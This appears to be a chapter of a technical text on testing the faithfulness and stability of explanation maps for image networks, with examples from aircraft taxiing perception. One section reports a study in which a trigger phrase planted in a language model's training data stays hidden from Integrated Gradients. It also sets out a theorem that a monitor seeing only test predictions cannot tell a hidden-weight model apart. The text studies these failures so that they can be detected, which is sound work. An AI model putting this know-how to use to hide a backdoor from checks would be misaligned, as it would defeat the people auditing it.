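Some maps are too coarse to show what the network used. ResNet-50, a common image network, reduces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells in its last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM is usually applied. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a distant pedestrian, a traffic cone and a stretch of kerb can share one cell. Enlarging the grid smooths the map but doesn't separate them. Earlier layers have finer grids, but *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reports that the standard methods typically produce noisy maps there that distinguish classes less well.

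A heat map can't show which of two cues mattered if they overlap everywhere in the image, even at a finer resolution. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives background texture and colour cast as examples. Fog and the colour of evening light would cause the same problem for a car's perception model. As a partial remedy, the study describes computing attributions in a deeper layer, where separate channels may respond to the two cues, and then clustering the images by their attributions.

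The display can also hide scores that the method calculated correctly. Suppose a shadow covers 2,000 pixels with an attribution of 0.001 each, and a centreline covers 50 pixels with 0.02 each. The shadow contributes 2.0 to the output and the centreline 1.0. If the software hides everything below a tenth of the highest score, the cut-off is 0.002 and the shadow disappears, although it accounts for two thirds of the total. Adding the scores within each region before applying a threshold would prevent this error.

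### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in PNAS in 2024, that such failures extend beyond a few badly behaved functions for every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness was introduced earlier with Integrated Gradients; when the baseline consists of several images, the model's output is compared with its average output on those images. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input receives the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used implementation of Shapley values, have both properties.

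The theorems concern a user who wants to know how the output responds when one input xⱼ moves by at most δ. They assume that some of the baseline's values for xⱼ lie outside that range, as black usually does. They also assume that the models under consideration can combine any behaviour inside the range with a piecewise linear function outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any number φ, some model has exactly that behaviour and an attribution of φ for xⱼ.

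The proof is short when the baseline is a single image. Choose a model that depends on xⱼ alone. By linearity and completeness,

aⱼ = f(xⱼ) − f(x′ⱼ)

so the attribution depends on the function's values at only two points. The local behaviour fixes the first value. The second is free, so one sets it to f(xⱼ) − φ and joins the pieces with straight lines. For example, let xⱼ be 0.8 and the baseline 0. One model stays at 0.5 between 0.7 and 0.9 and falls to 0 at the baseline, which gives an attribution of 0.5 although small changes to the pixel have no effect. Another rises steeply through 0.5 at xⱼ = 0.8 but returns to 0.5 at the baseline. Its attribution is zero, and small changes to the pixel matter a great deal.

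It follows that no rule for telling two local behaviours apart from the attribution alone can guarantee more than

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the share of cases with the behaviour of interest that the rule catches, and specificity the share of other cases it correctly passes. Flipping a coin achieves a sum of 1. The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, though, and trained networks could be easier to read than the worst case.

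Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. They moved one input by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution predicted how the network's output responded. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests are weak evidence about whole regions, because they treated each pixel as a separate feature and a single pixel rarely has much effect on a classification. The theorem, however, also applies to groups of inputs.

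If the model is linear, the common methods still recover its behaviour. The gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change to the input affects the output, which Integrated Gradients and SHAP can't guarantee. An Integrated Gradients score still gives an input's correct share of the difference in output between the image and the baseline, but it isn't a reliable guide to how the output changes near the image.

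For anything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly by changing the input and recording the output. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, n random trials within δ detect an effect of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough to reach 92% for a single pixel. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may act together, and exceeding 90% for ten pixels takes roughly 20,000. At a millisecond each, they take about 20 seconds, which is acceptable in a laboratory but far too slow between two camera frames.

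### Searching for a planted cue

Researchers can check a map against a known answer by training a network to rely on a planted cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They marked one class with a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as reliant on the cue if adding it to images of other classes moved more than 85% of them into the marked class.

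Someone who knew about the tag could find it fairly easily. On hand X-rays with the tag, the maps from four methods had a structural similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. But networks that did not rely on the tag also produced maps with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to it, so a bright spot on the tag is weak evidence that a network relies on the tag. All the methods struggled with the blur.

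An unknown cue is harder to find because the images at hand may not contain it. On hand X-rays without the tag, maps from networks that relied on the tag and maps from normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert a practitioner to the cue. The maps did differ, especially for the three methods with lower similarity, but maps also differ between retrained networks with no planted cue, and practitioners rarely have a clean network for comparison. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may reveal unknown cues.

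Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier for use. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with gradient maps averaged over noisy copies of the image. With the maps, the median was still 3 when participants knew which cues to suspect. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Only informed participants who saw scores for named concepts, such as "tag", rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

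The 2026 watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues separated the presence of a cue from the network's reliance on it. In one training set the watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, in another on half of each, and in a third on none. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark carried no information. Yet the explanation maps barely reflected this reliance. Whether the watermark was in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance the maps assigned to that area. Whether the network had learned to use the watermark as a clue, by training on the first set rather than the second, explained only 2% to 3%.

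When a picture had no watermark, a network from the first group could use that as evidence of a cat. The maps gave the area where the watermark would have been no more than average importance, so they left out evidence the network had learned to use.

Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps mostly reflect visual prominence rather than what the network has learned. Part of this conclusion goes too far, because networks that had never seen the watermark in training also did worse when it appeared. Their outputs therefore depended on it, and a faithful map should show some of that dependence. The tiny difference between the maps for the first two groups is harder to defend, because those groups clearly differed in how much they relied on the watermark.

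The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows that the result can depend heavily on the method when a cue is absent. In its demonstration, a network had learned that a white square in the corner means "automobile". On marked images, the peak of the gradient map fell on the square 96% of the time and the peak of Grad-CAM 100%. On unmarked images, the peaks fell in that corner 56% and 92% of the time. These results are better than the watermark results would suggest, but the test checked only a corner that its designers already knew to examine.

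Comparing whole sets of maps works better than inspecting them one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called OSCAR, which ranks image regions by their typical importance to three networks: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a suspected attribute, such as a person's sex. If the rankings for the first and third networks correlate beyond what the balanced network's ranking explains, the audited network has probably used the attribute. These partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, and they generally fell as the team balanced the training data.

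OSCAR requires a label for the suspected attribute and images that are aligned with each other. A camera fixed to a wing produces better-aligned images than one in city traffic. An engineer could use OSCAR to test the attribute "shadow in view", but would first have to suspect that shadows matter. The method also produces a single map for the whole dataset. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias* (2026) builds on it by computing a map for each image and grouping those with similar patterns.

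Reference data also helped in *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), a study of classifiers that combine images with text. For each prediction, its method splits credit between the image and the text, then compares that split with the model's usual one. In the test, it flagged every prediction that followed a planted image cue and 73.8% of those that followed a planted text cue, with no false alarms. A camera-only model has no such split to monitor. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the share of training images that contain a planted coloured block, from none to all. This makes it possible to check whether an explanation method's scores track the model's growing reliance on the block.

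### An input that is zero in every test

The planted cues so far changed some outputs that a tester could observe. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, consider an input that has no effect on any test image. Let f be a model with score s(x), and let v be an input that is always zero in the test data. A second model f′ has the score

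s′(x) = s(x) + W v

where W is a large weight. Their separation theorem states that such a pair can be identical under every check of predictions on the test data and still differ by any chosen amount in their explanations and substantially in their accuracy after deployment.

The proof has three steps. Since v is zero throughout the test data, Wv is zero and both models give the same score for every image. Their accuracy, confidence and calibration are therefore identical. The gradient with respect to v, however, is 0 for f and W for f′. Shakhovska and colleagues average the absolute gradients over a set of reference inputs to get a global sensitivity profile, and define fidelity as the cosine similarity between a model's profile and that of f. If f is linear and its weights have length n, the fidelity of f′ is

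n / √(n² + W²)

which falls towards zero as W grows. Finally, if v equals 1 for some inputs after deployment, their scores shift by W and some predictions flip. In a numerical check with W = 8, fidelity fell from 1.00 to 0.19 and deployment accuracy from 0.82 to 0.41, while the predictions on the test data stayed exactly the same.

A monitor that receives only the test images, their labels and the predictions can therefore do no better than chance at telling these two models apart. The result doesn't require the input v to be exactly zero. When Shakhovska and colleagues let v vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, the coverage of the models' prediction sets differed by less than 0.005, while the gap in fidelity stayed near 0.4. For an aircraft, the input could be a shadow that never appears because every test flight took place under cloud.

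The theorem is an existence result. Its proof constructs one pair of models and gives no estimate of how often trained networks contain such a weight. Its "fidelity" also differs from faithfulness as defined here. The profile of f′ correctly shows that f′ is sensitive to v, but scores badly only because it differs from the profile of f. Using the measure therefore requires a reference model that someone already trusts.

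The theorem also does not imply that an ordinary attribution map would show the weight. On a test image, where v = 0, the gradient with respect to v is W, so a gradient map does show it. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives zero because it multiplies by v − 0. Occlusion with a black patch also gives zero because it replaces a zero with a zero, and Shapley values with the same baseline are zero too. The gradient is also zero if the extra term is W · max(0, v − 0.5), which is flat at v = 0. The profile would then reveal the weight only if some reference inputs had v above 0.5.

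Shakhovska and colleagues report such a failure in a language model trained to predict which Telegram messages people would forward most. They planted a trigger phrase in the training data. Once the phrase was in a fifth of one class's examples, it worked in 99% of cases, but Integrated Gradients on clean messages did not reveal it. With a simpler linear classifier, the profile's distance from its reference rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack grew stronger. By then the attack succeeded 88% of the time, but the distance was still below 0.20, the limit at which their own certificate would have failed.

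The paper concludes that detecting this kind of fault requires access to the model's internals, which is true if the tester has only the test data. A tester who can feed the model new inputs could detect the fault without knowing any weights, by setting v to 1 and seeing the score jump by W. With a dozen inputs, this takes a dozen trials. In a camera image, however, the trigger might be a pattern spread over hundreds of pixels, and the tester would not know which pattern to try.

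## How is faithfulness tested, and how far can the tests be trusted?

Most tests of faithfulness change an input and record the output, which would expose the hidden weight in the last example. The tester removes the pixels that a map scores highly and checks whether the output changes as the map implies. Researchers can rarely compare a map directly with the right answer, because if they already knew which inputs the network depends on, they wouldn't need the map. They use several families of tests to get round this, and the results often differ on which explanation method is best.

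### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test replaces pixels with a baseline such as black, in order from highest to lowest attribution. It records the model's score after each step and computes the area under the resulting curve. A small area is good because it means the score fell early. The insertion test starts with a completely masked image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a large area is good.

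For the obstacle detector at (0.81, 0.80), a map that ranks x₁ first gives scores of 0.80 and then 0, a deletion total of 0.80. Ranking x₂ first gives a total of 0.81. The totals hardly differ because either pixel alone keeps the score high. The gradient, (1, 0), and the Shapley values, (0.41, 0.40), both rank x₁ first, so they get the same total, although the gradient gives x₂ no credit and the Shapley values give it about half. As Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) point out in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, these scores depend only on the order of the pixels. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also uses a variant that looks for the smallest removal that changes the predicted class. With the detector's threshold of 0.5, that means removing both pixels, in either order.

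The choice of baseline can determine which method does best, even for a linear model. For the score s = x₁ + 3x₂ with pixel values (0.9, 0.2), blackening x₁ lowers the score by 0.9 and blackening x₂ lowers it by 0.6, so a map does better if it ranks x₁ first, as Integrated Gradients does. If the tester instead darkens each pixel by the same small amount, changing x₂ lowers the score three times as much as changing x₁, and the plain gradient, (1, 3), does better.

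In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE are all optimal for any linear model when the baseline is zero. They concluded that the plain gradient is optimal when the test adds random noise to the removed pixels. However, their noise is positive on average, so it raises the score of a positively weighted pixel, and the order that minimises the total is the gradient's order reversed. In either order, the pixel's own brightness no longer counts. They also compared more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 network, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the baseline. The insertion ranking was much steadier across 11 baselines, but not for a reassuring reason.

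### When the test measures the mask

The main objection to removal tests is that masked images are unlike anything in the network's training data. If black patches cover half of a photograph, the output may change sharply because of the patches themselves, regardless of what they hide.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network can lose because masked pictures are unfamiliar to it. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on pictures masked in the same way reached 63.53%. The masked pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and about five sixths of the original loss came from the network's unfamiliarity with them.

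Insertion suffers most from this problem because it begins with a fully masked image. Picard and colleagues measured how far each masked image lay from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images outside the range of the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images more like the training data. A map can therefore score well on insertion if the pixels it ranks highest quickly make the image look normal again. That would explain why the insertion ranking hardly depends on the baseline.

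Blank images aren't neutral either. Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 several common baseline images on their own, with no photograph, and the network confidently predicted a class for most of them.

One remedy is to fill the gaps with natural-looking content from an image generator, but this can restore the evidence the tester meant to remove. Picard and colleagues use the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The generator replaces the snow with more snow, so the prediction stays the same and a correct map gets a poor score. On a runway, a generator that repaints a missing piece of centreline would cause the same mistake.

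*DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read scanned documents, chooses its baseline by masking random parts of the input with several candidates and keeping the one that lowers the model's performance least. The rationale is that every candidate removes information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes from the unfamiliar look of the mask. This is doubtful. Picard and colleagues found that the baselines closest to the training data also removed the least information, so a baseline that lowers performance only slightly may have left the evidence in place.

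Picard and colleagues propose a separate baseline for each network. They adjust an image until the signals entering the network's last layer are close to zero, so that only the layer's constants determine the output. This removed more information than the standard baselines for a given distance from the training data, although the search may not find the best such image. But in a network that estimates position, the constant in the last layer is itself a position on the runway, so even this baseline doesn't represent "no information".

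### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with unfamiliar masks. The tester computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring share of pixels with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A better map should cause a larger drop in accuracy. The team tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, which took more than a thousand training runs.

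One test of faithfulness removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy falls. The procedure was first checked on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried any information. The check used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking wrongly looked informative. With retraining, accuracy correctly held until all 12 useless inputs, 75% of the total, had been removed. In tests on photographs, rankings from gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. Only methods that square many noisy gradient maps before averaging them, or take their variance, clearly beat it.

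However, ROAR tests retrained networks, which may not rely on the same inputs as the network the map explains. If ROAR removes x₁ from every image, a retrained obstacle detector can use x₂ instead and lose almost no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend removing different shares of the pixels to look for the point where accuracy suddenly drops.

A more serious problem arises when a network relies on the wrong input. Suppose the first of two pixels always determines the correct label and the second is random, but a badly trained network relies on the second. A faithful map highlights the second pixel. Removing that pixel leaves the useful one in place, so the retrained network makes no mistakes and the map gets the worst possible score. A program that always highlights the first pixel gets the best possible score without examining the network. *On Pitfalls of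 RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) uses an example of this kind to prove that a map with no information about the model can score higher than one that reveals exactly what the explanation method was meant to show.

Song and colleagues also found that ROAR gives better scores to maps that highlight compact patches. Networks retrained on bird photographs reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither mask used any information about a network. Blurring a map makes its mask more compact, and this improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons even though blurring cannot add information about the network.

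The shape of the mask can also help the retrained network, because the positions of the missing pixels are informative, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. ROAD, a 2022 successor that needs less computation, fills each gap with a noisy blend of neighbouring pixels, which makes the mask's outline harder to detect and removes the need for retraining. ROAD still favours compact patches. When Song and colleagues repeated the blurring experiment with it, the score improved in 78 of 81 comparisons.

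### Infidelity

Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

E[ (I · a − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

where I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the image x, a is the explanation and E is the average over all the changes tested. The term I · a is the drop in output that the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the drop that actually occurs. Zero is a perfect result.

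Suppose the tester removes x₁, x₂ or both, each with probability 1/3, from the obstacle detector's input at (0.81, 0.80). The gradient (1, 0) predicts that removing x₁ lowers the score by 0.81, but the true drop is 0.01, so the squared error is 0.64. The gradient correctly predicts no drop for removing x₂ alone and a drop of 0.81 for removing both, so the mean squared error over the three removals is about 0.21. For methods that express their scores as drops in output, such as Shapley values, the prediction is the sum of the removed pixels' scores.

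| Explanation | Predicted drop for x₁, x₂, both | Squared errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient or Integrated Gradients | 0.81, 0, 0.81 | 0.64, 0, 0 | 0.21 |
| Occlusion of one pixel | 0.01, 0, 0.01 | 0, 0, 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Shapley values | 0.41, 0.40, 0.81 | 0.16, 0.16, 0 | 0.11 |
| Best possible pair of scores | 0.28, 0.27, 0.54 | 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.07 |
| True drop | 0.01, 0, 0.81 | | |

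No pair of scores can bring the error to zero, because the effect of removing both pixels is not the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. A poor infidelity score can therefore result from the limits of giving each pixel one number, and not only from a fault in the explanation method.

The result also depends on which changes the tester makes. If the tester darkens the pixels by only 0.005 instead of removing them, the gradient predicts every drop exactly and does better than the Shapley values. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that the gradient is optimal for tiny changes to single pixels, occlusion for removing one pixel at a time, and Shapley values for a particular mixture of random subsets. The choice of changes can therefore determine in advance which method scores best, so the tester should choose changes that matter in use, such as dirt on the lens or a shadow across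 the runway.

Removing scattered pixels from an image is a poor test of faithfulness, because the neighbouring pixels still carry most of the information. Yeh and colleagues propose removing squares instead, and *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also favours changes that cover connected regions.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tested the infidelity metric by deliberately damaging explanations and checking whether the intact versions scored better. They did in 96.2% of cases when the damage was heavy random noise, but in only 34.7%, worse than chance, when the explanation's values were shuffled among the wrong inputs. Shuffling leaves the sizes of the values unchanged, and the paper concludes that infidelity largely measures size.

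### Random weights and planted causes

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test that needs no masks. They gradually replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. In a second version, they trained a network on randomly assigned labels, so it could not learn what the classes look like. If a map barely changes in either case, it is not evidence of what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation fails the first version, as described earlier.

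Passing this test proves little, because a program that draws a new random map every time also passes, as does a method that reverses the sign of every gradient. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a comparison on satellite and aerial images, acknowledges the problem with random maps but still considers the test useful for identifying methods whose output depends little on the model.

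Planted causes come closer to giving the tester a correct answer to compare with. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) describes one such benchmark, BAM, which pastes objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes. One network learns to name the object and another learns to name the scene. A saliency method should give the dog's pixels much more credit in the first network than in the second, and BAM scores the method by the difference. A method that simply highlights conspicuous objects would score poorly because, for the same picture, it would give the dog the same credit in both networks.

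As with the watermark in the last section, the tester still has to confirm that the network relies on the planted cause. A method that finds a sharp-edged object could also fail to find fog or a faint shadow.

An engineer can use a flight simulator to run such a test on a real cause, such as the shadows that disturbed TaxiNet. The engineer could render the same frame with and without the shadow, then compare the shift in the position estimate with the shadow's score on the map.

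### How far the metrics disagree

Insertion and deletion can produce conflicting results for the same maps. Myana and colleagues compared six methods on MobileNetV4, a compact network. Guided Integrated Gradients, which follows a path that avoids large gradients, ranked second by insertion and last by deletion. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.43, where 1 means the same order. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion also rank methods differently, and that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong method, has outscored leading methods on existing metrics.

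Other metrics may fail to distinguish between the methods. Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of pixels and checks whether removing groups with higher total attribution changes the output more. The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* found average correlations between −0.07 and 0.09 for all methods, and no evidence that the methods differed (p = 0.57). Each trial removed less than half a percent of the picture, probably too little to affect the output much, and the paper limits its conclusion to these settings. A related score, computed by removing pixels in order of attribution, was 0.23 for Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 but −0.09 on a transformer called MaxViT.

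Tests that compare maps with an object's outline are no more consistent. In the same benchmark, for one transformer, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the object's bounding box in every picture, but only 51% of the map's total score lay within the object's exact outline. A random point would land in the box about 60% of the time.

Turning a map into a yes-or-no mask requires another arbitrary choice, the threshold. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports that the threshold alone can reverse a ranking, and proposes averaging over all thresholds. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) ranked several reference masks using scores with and without a threshold. The two rankings agreed fairly well on two-dimensional synthetic images, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. On MosMed, a medical dataset, the average τ was negative. Both kinds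 of score mostly measure plausibility.

Developers have also begun to train methods on the metrics. One recent method generates curved paths between the baseline and the image, steered by a model trained to predict the difference between insertion and deletion scores. According to Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, the developers' own experiments show that the method keeps 96% to 99% of its best score without the steering. Kavak and Wachinger also found that straight paths from random-noise baselines matched or beat the generated paths they tested. The reported gains of such methods therefore seem to come mainly from the change of baseline.

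The same concern applies when developers retrain the classifier. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its training method improved insertion scores by 52.1% and deletion scores by 62.2%. But the training targets came from a search for image regions that support the prediction on their own and leave little support behind when removed, which is close to what the two tests measure. Accuracy on geometrically transformed images is more independent evidence, and it rose by only 0.55 and 0.33 percentage points on the two networks tested.

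Researchers often combine the two scores by subtracting deletion from insertion, but Picard and colleagues found that the ranking still changed with the baseline. A high insertion score also does not show that the network processes a partial image in the same way as a full one. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) interprets the score more narrowly, as evidence that the retained pixels are enough to produce the prediction along that sequence of masks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that insertion, deletion and a version of faithfulness correlation were all poor predictors of how useful explanations were to people in practice.

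A comparison is more convincing if the methods rank in the same order across several baselines and mask shapes, and if they beat simple controls. Hooker and colleagues used a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network. Song and colleagues' results suggest adding a random rectangle and a blurred copy of each map as controls.

### What changes for control

The image comparisons above concern classifiers, for which removing evidence should lower the score of the predicted class. Removing evidence can move a position estimate in either direction. Masking one edge of the runway might move the estimate a metre to the left, and masking the other edge might move it back, so the tester needs to record the size of the change, |f(masked image) − f(x)|, at every step. This measure can still mislead when the aircraft is on the centreline, where the correct estimate is zero.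 If the network also outputs zero for a heavily masked image, the curve stays flat even though the evidence has been removed.

Infidelity needs less adaptation because its definition covers any real-valued output. For a position estimate in metres, infidelity is in square metres. The tester still has to choose which output to test, because the choice can change whether an explanation is correct. If masking a region shifts the position and heading estimates by amounts that cancel in the steering law, an attribution score of zero for that region is right for the steering command but wrong for both estimates.

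Squared error also treats mistakes as equal when their consequences differ. The gradient and occlusion maps for the obstacle detector both have an infidelity of 0.21. The gradient exaggerates the effect of losing one pixel, which might lead someone to clean the lens unnecessarily. The occlusion map predicts a drop of 0.01 if both pixels go dark, but the detector would then miss the obstacle. Similarly, an unexpected shift of half a metre matters little for an aircraft on the centreline, but takes one that is already 1.2 metres away past Boeing's limit. A tester can give more dangerous errors more weight, but the weights have to come from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle.

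Finally, a score computed on separate frames doesn't measure effects over a sequence of actions. Suppose a marking shifts the position estimate by 0.3 metres, but the map attributes none of the shift to it. If the shift persists, the aircraft ends up 0.3 metres off the line, yet the map's average error per frame may be smaller than that of a map with one large mistake. The test set may also lack the frames the aircraft would encounter after an error. Some removal tests track the vehicle's path instead, and these are best discussed with the control systems that act on explanations.

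| Test | What a bad result can refute | What a good result cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | The top-ranked pixels control the output under this baseline | The sizes of the scores are right, or the pixels mattered more than the mask |
| ROAR and ROAD | The removed pixels hold evidence that the rest of the image lacks | The original network used those pixels |
| Infidelity | The scores predict the effects of the tested changes | The scores are right for other changes or over several frames |
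| Random weights | The map depends on what the network learned | The map shows that dependence correctly |
| Planted cause | The method reliably finds this kind of cause | The method finds unknown causes in other networks |

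## How is stability measured when the prediction is held fixed?

To test stability, the tester changes the image slightly, computes the explanation map again and measures how much it has changed. Stability is easier to measure than faithfulness because the test compares two maps with each other, not with the network's behaviour, so the tester doesn't need to know which inputs the network relied on. The result still depends heavily on which changes the tester tries and which pairs of images are included.

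### Two measures of the largest change

Max-sensitivity, introduced earlier, is the largest change in the map within a radius r of the image x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed dividing by the size of the change to the image. The result is the local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖  over all x′ ≠ x with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

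The two measures differ for the gradient map of the obstacle detector, which outputs the larger of two pixel values. At (0.81, 0.80), the map flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1) once the image crosses the line x₁ = x₂, about 0.007 away. With r = 0.01, max-sensitivity is 1.41 and L is 200. At (0.801, 0.800), the line is ten times closer. Max-sensitivity is still 1.41, but L rises to 2,000, and it grows without limit as the image approaches the line. Yeh and colleagues preferred max-sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the attributions do. Max-sensitivity is at most r times L, so a small L guarantees a small max-sensitivity, but not the reverse.

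Both measures depend on the scale of the attribution map. Dividing every attribution by 1,000 makes a method look 1,000 times as stable, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that this makes different methods hard to compare. Dividing the change in the map by the map's size corrects for this.

Correcting for the size of the numbers in a map can change a stability result greatly. Myana and colleagues tested a variant of Integrated Gradients that they had designed to be stable. On ResNet-101, its max-sensitivity was about 8,000 times lower than that of ordinary Integrated Gradients. Its score was only about 28 times lower on a relative measure, which compares the percentage change in the map with the percentage change in the image. Most of the 8,000-fold difference therefore reflects the smaller numbers in the variant's maps.

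### Which pairs of images count

If a small change to the input turns "pedestrian" into "cyclist", the two maps explain different outputs, and there is no reason to expect them to match. Including such pairs would attribute the network's instability to the explanation method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola described in words the condition that the prediction stay the same, but their formula omits it. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) includes it in the formula, so x′ counts only if the network predicts the same class for it as for x.

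Scoring only the pairs of original and changed images that get the same prediction can make a network look more stable than it is. Suppose one network keeps its prediction for 90% of the changed images and another for only 10%. The second network's stability score then comes from the few images on which it is least easily disturbed, so it may look better than it should. Reports of a stability score therefore need to include the retention rate, which is the share of pairs kept for scoring.

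Confidence can also fall sharply without changing the predicted class. The obstacle detector's threshold is 0.5, so a pair of images with scores of 0.81 and 0.51 passes the filter even though the second is barely detected. If the map also changes, it may correctly reflect a loss of evidence. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give an example without this ambiguity. They searched for a damaging change to a photograph of a bull mastiff. The network's confidence in the breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient maps were very different.

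Agarwal and colleagues divide the relative change in the map by the change in the network's logits, the raw class scores before their conversion to probabilities. A 50% change in the map gives a score of 50 if the logits change by 0.01, and 0.25 if they change by 2. Because the score becomes extremely large when the logits hardly change, Agarwal and colleagues set a minimum for the denominator, and the worst scores then depend on that minimum.

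A simpler rule is to exclude any pair whose score changes by more than a tolerance ε, as for regression networks. It is better to apply this rule to logits than to probabilities. With two classes, a drop in probability of only 0.0009, from 0.9999 to 0.999, means that the gap between the logits has shrunk from 9.2 to 6.9.

### Lining up the maps

If the tester moves a whole picture 20 pixels to the right, a correct map moves 20 pixels to the right too. Comparing the old and new maps pixel by pixel would count this as instability. The property to test for is equivariance:

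a(g(x)) = g(a(x))

where g is the shift, rotation or reflection. The tester has to reverse g on the new map before comparing it with the old one. A change in brightness moves nothing, so the map should simply stay the same.

*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) keeps only pairs of explanation maps with the same predicted class, realigns them and averages their structural similarity to get a consistency score, C. A second score, S, measures how much the maps differ when the prediction changes, either because the image has changed or because the network is at an earlier stage of training. The final score is the harmonic mean, 2CS / (C + S). A method that returned the same map for every frame would be perfectly consistent under changes in brightness, but it would score poorly on S because its map would also stay the same when the prediction changed.

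They tested seven methods on five datasets, using networks they had trained for each dataset and for the kinds of change in the test. Grad-CAM had the highest average consistency and the highest overall score, 64.7%, compared with 61.3% for Integrated Gradients. Its weakest result was 44.0%, for a ResNet-50 network that identifies bird species. That result may be partly unfair to Grad-CAM, because if a network changes its answer to a similar species but still relies on the same head and beak, the two maps should overlap, yet S is higher when they differ.

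Shifted pictures are less useful for testing TaxiNet. A sideways shift changes the picture much as moving the aircraft off the centreline would, so the position estimate should change and the pair should fail the filter. Rotating the picture may disturb the heading estimate in the same way. Changes in brightness, sensor noise and compression are better suited, provided the estimate stays within its tolerance.

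### Random changes and the worst case

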